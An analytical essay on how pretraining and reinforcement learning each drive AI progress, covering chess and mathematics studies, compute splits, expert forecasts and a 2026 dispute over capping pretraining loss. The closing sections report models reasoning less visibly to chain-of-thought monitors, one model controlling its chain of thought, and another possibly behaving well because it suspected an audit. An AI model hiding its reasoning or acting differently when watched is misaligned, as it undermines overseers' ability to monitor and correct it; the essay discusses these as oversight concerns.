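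Pretraining also affected the performance RL could reach. The 20-million-parameter model was small enough for the team to continue RL until the gains began to level off, which they did from ten checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining. The estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were generally higher for checkpoints with lower loss.

The researchers then pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. They saved 14 versions during pretraining and gave each one the same fine-tuning and RL. Versions with a lower loss again scored higher after RL and improved faster during it. The result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to chess, but the experiment covers only one model size and one subject.

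### What reinforcement learning did to the chess models

A chess position allows only a limited number of moves, so the researchers could estimate the probability of every legal move before and after RL. They then tested whether RL only makes likely choices more likely, as Karan and Du's sampling method does. Raising every probability to the power 1.35 gave the best match, but this explained only about 17% of the change. In some positions, RL had changed the probabilities in ways that no single exponent could reproduce.

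On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes promoted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three moves, but it also strengthened wrong moves the model preferred. On one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. RL eventually made the right move the most likely, but a different wrong move kept a substantial share of the probability.

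This could be why the same RL achieves more with a better base model. As pretraining improves, the model already leans towards the right answer on more puzzles, and on those puzzles RL reinforces the right move more often than a wrong one. The paper doesn't test this explanation directly.

RL did less to improve planning. The models learned to consider more candidate moves and choose better among them, but they didn't look much further ahead and still had trouble with continuations of more than five moves.

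### Dividing a growing budget

A developer whose budget grows has to decide how much of the increase to spend on RL. The paper doesn't publish all the constants needed to calculate this, so the following example uses invented ones. Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds *a* points to a model's score and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds *b* points. The score is highest when RL gets a fixed share of the total:

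$$\text{score} = a\log_{10}C_{\text{pre}} + b\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}} + \text{constant} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{pre}} + C_{\text{RL}}} = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

With *a* = 16 and *b* = 4, RL should get 20% of compute, so a developer with 100 units would use 80 for pretraining and 20 for RL. If the budget then rises to 1,000 units, the developer has three obvious options.

| Plan | Pretraining | RL | Gain (points) |
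|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best split | 800 | 200 | 20.0 |
| Freeze RL | 980 | 20 | 17.4 |
| Freeze pretraining | 80 | 920 | 6.7 |

Freezing RL reduces this developer's 20-point gain by only 2.6 points. If both kinds of training added 10 points per tenfold increase, the developer would start with an even split, and freezing RL would reduce the gain to 12.8 points. The loss from freezing RL therefore depends heavily on how much RL adds compared with pretraining, and nobody outside the laboratories has a reliable figure for commercial models.

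In the chess study, RL's best share of compute rises with the budget. The fitted law puts it at about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model becomes the best choice, and about 28% where a 680-million-parameter model does. This is partly because RL works faster after more pretraining. In the study's fits, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 1.6 to 1.9 more points when the model has been pretrained on ten times as many tokens. In the invented example, raising *b* from 4 to 5.7 would raise RL's best share from 20% to 26%.

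The exact split doesn't matter much, because the predicted score changes little near the best share. In the invented example, halving RL's share from 20% to 10% lowers the predicted score by 0.4 points.

The researchers found that with a small compute budget, starting RL early gave worse results because the extra RL didn't make up for the weaker base model. As the budget for a model of fixed size grew, further pretraining helped less, and RL became the better use of additional compute. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of compute in the best result at each budget rose from 5% to 32%. These findings are for success on the first attempt. When the larger models had 16 attempts, RL barely raised the chance of at least one success, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

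A frontier developer can't use these shares to decide how to divide its budget. The largest budget in the researchers' calculation is 10²¹ FLOP, and a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 500,000 times larger. The law loses accuracy even when it is extrapolated much less far. The researchers left out all the 680-million-parameter models and predicted their results from the smaller ones, the largest of which was more than a quarter of that size. The typical error was 4.8 points, about three times the error for the other sizes.

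The law also can't hold indefinitely, because it adds the same number of points for every tenfold increase in RL compute, and no model can solve more than 100% of the puzzles. If RL's share of the budget kept rising, it would eventually take the whole budget and leave no pretrained model for RL to start from.

More data also helps more quickly in chess than in language. A tenfold increase in data removes about 79% of the data term in the chess scaling law, but only about 48% with the exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues found for language. The gains from more games therefore become small relatively soon, which may be why it makes sense to give RL a growing share in chess. Chess puzzles also require no general knowledge, and their answers are always easy to check.

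### Do larger models learn more from each reward?

The chess results suggest that RL improves a model faster after more pretraining, with the size of the model mattering less. Language models up to 72 billion parameters provide evidence about size. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied the same RL to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, starting at 0.5 billion parameters, with about 50,000 mathematics problems. They measured the share of test problems that each model still got wrong, F, and found that it fell with RL compute C as

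$$\log F = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

Here k is the model's learning efficiency. For example, if k were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove 11% of the remaining errors, and if k were 0.1, it would remove 21%. E sets the starting level. Efficiency rises with the number of parameters N but levels off towards a maximum, K_max. A model with N₀ parameters has half the maximum efficiency, and one with 9N₀ has 90% of it.

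Larger models learned more from the same number of problems, and generally more from the same compute. The gain in efficiency shrank noticeably above 32 billion parameters. With small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one because each step used less compute, so it could take more steps. A developer who keeps enlarging base models without changing the RL recipe should therefore expect gains in learning efficiency to level off, although a bigger model would still start RL with a higher score.

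Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in Meta's Llama 3 models, but models of similar size still performed differently. After the same kind of RL, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model got about 50% of the test problems right, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model got about 59%. The difference must come largely from what the two companies did before this RL, which includes pretraining and, for these versions, fine-tuning to follow instructions.

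A fixed set of practice problems may also stay useful for longer than it seems. When Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant, repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times did not significantly reduce accuracy. At 100 repetitions, the model overfitted. But they measured accuracy on a single attempt, and Chen and colleagues blame repetition for a loss of variety that appears only over many attempts.

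### Which abilities would keep improving?

Knowledge is the most likely gain from better pretraining, because a page of text can teach a model facts that a pass-or-fail reward can't. GPT-4.5's results on SimpleQA and o3-mini's high hallucination rate are both consistent with this. Models would keep learning more facts even if developers abandoned reasoning RL.

Short reasoning would probably improve too. GPT-4.5's gains in science and mathematics are the best evidence, but the two products compared differ in more than pretraining. Before RL, the chess models also solved more puzzles as their loss fell. Without reasoning RL, this progress would start from a much lower level, since a small reasoning model easily beat GPT-4.5 on AIME.

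If today's RL methods stayed in use but didn't improve, each new base model should also gain more from the same RL. The chess study, its mathematical follow-up and Tan and colleagues all support this, as do Khatri and colleagues, who found that a larger model needed only a sixth of the RL compute to overtake a smaller one. The benefit seems well established for tasks with checkable answers, but its size for frontier models is unknown. The flattening above 32 billion parameters is a reason to expect a smaller benefit than in the small models.

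Long tasks with tools depend most on RL. On SWE-bench, GPT-4.5 closed only a quarter of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini, a reasoning model. Epoch AI also finds that METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks models can complete, began growing 40% faster in October 2024, the month after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. This evidence is indirect, because a better harness can also lengthen the tasks a model completes. But GPT-4.5 scored higher than o3-mini on SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark.

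Even on long tasks, better pretraining could still improve ability if RL stood still. If a better base model raised the success rate of each step from 98% to 99%, the chance of completing 40 steps would rise from 45% to 67%. Improving at new kinds of work would be harder. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, RL on mathematics brought only marginal gains in programming and science, and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. Developers limited to today's RL tasks would have to rely on pretraining for everything those tasks don't cover, and pretraining text contains few complete records of someone working through a long job with tools.

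## What do forecasters expect, and where do they part?

Forecasters mostly agree that pretraining has kept improving since 2024, though unevenly, and that RL has added a great deal in programming and mathematics. They disagree about what will limit progress over the next few years. Some think it will be the money available for computers, while others expect better algorithms to make money matter less. A third group thinks that today's models learn in the wrong way and that more of the same training won't fix this.

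### How long can compute keep growing?

Vladimir Nesov, who traced OpenAI's modest base models to the limited memory of older chips, expects growing compute to carry pretraining until about 2030. In May 2025 he argued that spending on the largest training systems can't keep rising at its current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, compute would grow only a third to a quarter as fast, mainly through cheaper chips, and he estimates that repeating this decade's increase would take until about 2050. He also expects natural text to run out around 2029, and he suspects that RLVR mostly brings out abilities the base model already has.

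The slowdown needn't happen if revenue from models by 2030 is enough to pay for much larger computers. If it isn't, Nesov thinks the remaining progress could take decades.

His forecast also assumes that much better models need much larger training runs, and Anthropic's recent disclosures weaken that assumption. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, published its loss curves in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a response to Pachocki's post about OpenAI. The same day, Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less. Ryan Greenblatt had guessed ten times that figure for Claude Mythos Preview, which may be an exception, since McCandlish said only "most" models. The Chinese technology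 outlet 机器之心 gives details of the disclosures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Kaplan says most of the growth in capability over the past few years has come from better algorithms. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. At that size, the Chinchilla rule calls for only about 18 trillion tokens, so developers would also run short of text later. But Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all use it. The spending limit that worries Nesov could therefore slow the search for better algorithms even if developers could still train frontier models.

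Toby Ord expects returns to compute to diminish sooner. In October 2025 he argued that pretraining had slowed and that the gains RL offers for little compute were nearly exhausted. That would leave longer reasoning, which uses extra compute on every answer, as the main way to turn compute into ability. The pretraining losses from 2026 are evidence against his claim that pretraining had slowed, but Mowshowitz relays that Ord doubts OpenAI's measurements, so his forecast is unchanged.

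Anthropic's series weakens those doubts. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year, and then by another 0.025 in seven months, to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. Anthropic uses its own test data and units, so these values can't be compared with OpenAI's, but a fault in OpenAI's tokenizer or code sample can't explain why Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster. The pace roughly doubled at Anthropic, a smaller change than at OpenAI. Part of Anthropic's speedup may come from dating the last model before release and the earlier ones at release.

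Ord could still be right that tenfold increases in compute help little, even if models keep improving quickly, because algorithms may have produced most of the recent gains.

Dario Amodei treats pretraining and RL as two cases of the same thing. In his February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he repeated his view from 2017 that progress depends mainly on compute, broad data and an objective that keeps yielding gains with more training. Predicting text is one such objective, and RL supplies others. He said that RL scores were rising with the logarithm of training time, as pretraining results had. He also expected broader RL to generalise better, just as GPT-2, trained on a wide sample of the web, generalised better than GPT-1.

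Amodei gave a 90% chance that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His hunch was that it would take one to three years, which he put at about even odds. His remaining doubts included tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. His forecast depends on skills learned on checkable tasks transferring to these, but the evidence so far shows RL helping mainly with tasks related to the ones it was trained on.

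### Could AI improve pretraining by itself?

Pachocki expects the largest change to come from algorithms that AI systems find. OpenAI's run of results in mathematics came suddenly, and deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. He therefore thinks fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come just as suddenly, as soon as 2027, but he gives no probability.

The analogy is weakened by deep learning's greater reliance on experiment, which OpenAI partly concedes. A mathematician can check a proof at a desk, but researchers have to test an idea about pretraining in a training run, and an idea that works in a small run may fail in a large one. Even if a model proposed a thousand good ideas a day, the supply of chips would limit how quickly researchers could test them.

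Pachocki also doubts that alignment and monitoring research, even with AI's help, will advance fast enough for developers to use the full acceleration. He forecasts what could become possible, and he hopes developers will agree to hold some of it back.

It is easier to estimate when OpenAI might reach a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, the range where he expects new abilities. Its unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心. The dates below come from extrapolating the two rates that Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's released models.

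| Rate of decline | From 0.732 to 0.70 | From 0.732 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 nats a year (since February 2026) | 2.5 months | 4 months |
| 0.022 nats a year (2022 to early 2026) | 17 months | 28 months |

OpenAI would have such a model by spring 2027 at the recent rate, but not until 2028 or 2029 at the older rate. The recent rate is based on less than a year of releases and may not last.

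### Forecasts that something is missing

Ilya Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that current methods would make some more progress and then stall. He expects them to keep improving products, and he thinks companies could earn enormous revenues even after the stall. But he doesn't think these methods will lead to a system that learns as well as a person. He put such a system 5 to 20 years away. He called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, now with much bigger computers.

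His reason is that models generalise far worse than people do. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, with no outside reward for each correct action. On this view, neither a lower loss nor more RL removes the difference, because both make up for poor generalisation with more practice. The losses of 2026 and the solved mathematics problems show that the stall hadn't arrived a year later, but they don't refute him, since he gave no date for it and expected progress in the meantime. His forecast would look wrong if a model trained by today's methods could learn unfamiliar jobs from a few hours of instruction.

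Patel expects the next major step to come from continual learning, where a model keeps learning while it works. Today, a model can study a company's files within one session, but its parameters don't change, and the next session starts from the same point. Patel imagines many copies of a model doing different jobs and sending back what they learn, which the developer distils into a shared model. In December 2025 he expected laboratories to release a first version within a year, and thought human-level learning on the job would take another 5 to 10 years.

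This wouldn't necessarily be an advance in RL. A copy could learn from whether its work succeeded, which would be learning from a reward. It could also learn by predicting records of the work, such as a customer's reply or a colleague's correction, which would be much closer to pretraining on private data. So two people could agree with Patel about the next breakthrough but disagree about whether it supported the argument for unsupervised learning.

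Yann LeCun rejects large language models but not unsupervised learning. In January 2025, while still at Meta, he predicted that better systems would replace the current kind of language model within three to five years. He has since left to found AMI Labs, which works on world models. These learn from video and other sensory data and predict an abstract summary of what happens next instead of every pixel or token. LeCun thinks that text contains too little of what people know about the physical world, and that a system that only produces one token after another can't plan properly.

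He therefore still expects most learning to come from prediction and only a little from reinforcement learning. If he is right, progress through prediction continues, but the companies measuring their loss on text and code are working on the wrong kind of prediction. His forecast window runs from January 2028 to January 2030, so the strong results of 2026 don't yet settle whether he is right. They do make his timing look difficult, because language models would have to go from solving open problems to being replaced within about three years.

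David Silver's new company is based on nearly the opposite view, that RL should take over from imitation. Some founders of companies pursuing alternatives to language models want much more RL and others want very little, so investment in these alternatives is poor evidence for or against RL.

### What a combined trend leaves out

Forecasts of dates usually come from models that don't separate pretraining from RL. A prominent example comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research within a few years. The timeline model it published in December 2025 starts from METR's time horizon. In its simplest form, the horizon H grows with "effective compute":

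$$\log H = a + b\log(C \times S)$$

C is training compute and S is software efficiency, meaning everything that makes a given amount of compute more productive. In some versions of the model, each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. The model also lets improvements in AI speed up research. But it has no separate terms for pretraining and RL. A better recipe for either one raises S, and the model uses the past trend to set how much a rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon.

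The omission doesn't matter if both methods keep contributing in the same proportions. If one method stops contributing, the forecast depends on how much of the trend that method supplied. Suppose the horizon is now 16 hours and doubles every four months. Seven doublings would take it to about 2,000 hours, a working year. The table shows how long that would take if RL stopped contributing and pretraining continued as before.

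| Pretraining's share of the growth | New doubling time | Time to reach a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 months | 2.3 years |
| 75% | 5.3 months | 3.1 years |
| 50% | 8 months | 4.7 years |
| 25% | 16 months | 9.3 years |

These shares are invented, since nobody outside the laboratories knows the real share. The calculation also assumes that the two contributions add up on a logarithmic scale. If a better base model gains more from the same RL, as the experiments on chess and mathematics suggest, freezing the RL recipe would delay progress less than the table implies.

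In the 2026 figures, OpenAI's ECI score has sped up much less than its loss has fallen, according to 机器之心's account of METR's findings. Perhaps a lower loss adds little to that score, or perhaps pretraining began to contribute more just as the gains from RL were shrinking, which kept the total on trend. A forecast based only on the combined trend would be the same in both cases, but in the second, progress would depend on pretraining continuing at its new pace.

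Combining data from different companies can mislead in the same way. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the ECI's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, which led the field at the time. Anthropic's models did not speed up that year, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic caught up. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and progress at the frontier never reached four times its original rate.

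METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. nostalgebraist asks why it couldn't instead be the benefit of large-scale RL for reasoning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. This matters for forecasts because a one-off gain from a new training method would leave Anthropic progressing at a faster but steady rate, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could keep increasing that rate.

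The RL explanation fits Anthropic less well than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024 while its models' loss stayed flat, but the loss of Anthropic's models was clearly lower by April 2026 than it had been for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Better pretraining probably contributed to Anthropic's progress, whether or not AI helped develop it.

Ramez Naam objects to the horizon measure itself. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems can complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the AI 2027 scenario or an extended METR trend would predict. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can score. Those tasks also suit RLVR best, so a trend fitted to them may overstate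 what RL has added to ordinary work. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less of this kind, and four months is a short period for judging a trend.

### Should developers limit pretraining loss?

The disagreement over what drives progress became a policy dispute in November 2026, when Pachocki proposed that developers slow down according to their pretraining loss. They would agree on a limit, based on loss "and other measurements", and promise not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Then they would agree on the next limit. One possible milestone for moving to the next limit is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's chain of thought for signs of misconduct. PYMNTS notes that he named no first limit or date.

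Pachocki's case depends on his view that pretraining creates new abilities and later training mostly elicits them. If he is right, loss gives developers early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Ordinary benchmarks become useless once models score near 100%, while loss can keep falling for years. Developers can also measure loss before RL begins, and so before the model starts acting on its own in training environments.

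Kaplan supports publishing losses but opposes using them as the limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". RL may take a model far beyond that lower bound. Kaplan's evidence combines OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
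|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. The figures are also the clearest public comparison of the two methods at one company. Starting from GPT-4o, RL and longer reasoning added 22 points with almost no change in loss, while the much larger pretraining run behind GPT-4.5 added 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also have equal losses, but they score 130 and 140.5.

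These examples all date from 2024 and early 2025, when RL for reasoning was new and its first gains took little compute. The 27-point gain from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra came with a large fall in loss. But some progress in 2026 also came with little change in loss. Between Claude Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August, Anthropic's score rose from 169.9 to 174.6 while the loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248.

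Kaplan also objects that a developer could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, switch to text diffusion, which doesn't optimise the ordinary loss, or let the format of the test data drift from that of the training data. None of these changes has to weaken the model after RL, and customers don't choose a model for its loss. To lower its ECI score, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie than a change that raises the loss.

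His most consequential argument is that a limit on pretraining would push effort into RL. Developers could take a smaller base model and train it much more with RL. They could also move next-token prediction into the RL stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. Methods such as RLP, which reward a model for thoughts that help it predict text, make the second option technically plausible.

Kaplan thinks this would be more dangerous as well as ineffective. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and intense training can amplify a flaw in any of them. He also reports that in an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together, the models with stronger base models behaved better. On a scale where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

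Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved well because it suspected an audit. The comparison varies the base model but leaves the RL programme much the same. To test his prediction directly, Anthropic would have to train a small base model with unusually heavy RL and a large one with light RL, bring both to the same level of ability, and compare them.

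OpenAI wants the cap on pretraining in large part because models with lower pretraining loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this, and says that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than earlier models could. But he expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch, and thinks unrestricted RL under a cap on pretraining would be riskier.

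Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their dispute suggests. Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining as one weakness of his measure, and his phrase "and other measurements" could include a test after RL. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score such as the ECI, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside each company would check the figures. Anthropic has also suggested that developers wait some days before using a new frontier model for AI research.

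Limits on compute would avoid arguments about how to measure ability, but McCandlish's disclosure makes a simple threshold look outdated. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ FLOP to identify frontier models, and most Claude models from 2026 fall below it. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield (2026) would limit the total compute a company uses to improve AI instead of the size of a single run. They want a definition broad enough that a company can't escape the limit by relabelling its work, even if it covers some harmless research. Such a limit wouldn't push developers from pretraining to RL or the reverse. But developers could still find more efficient algorithms, and would then get more capability from the same compute each year.
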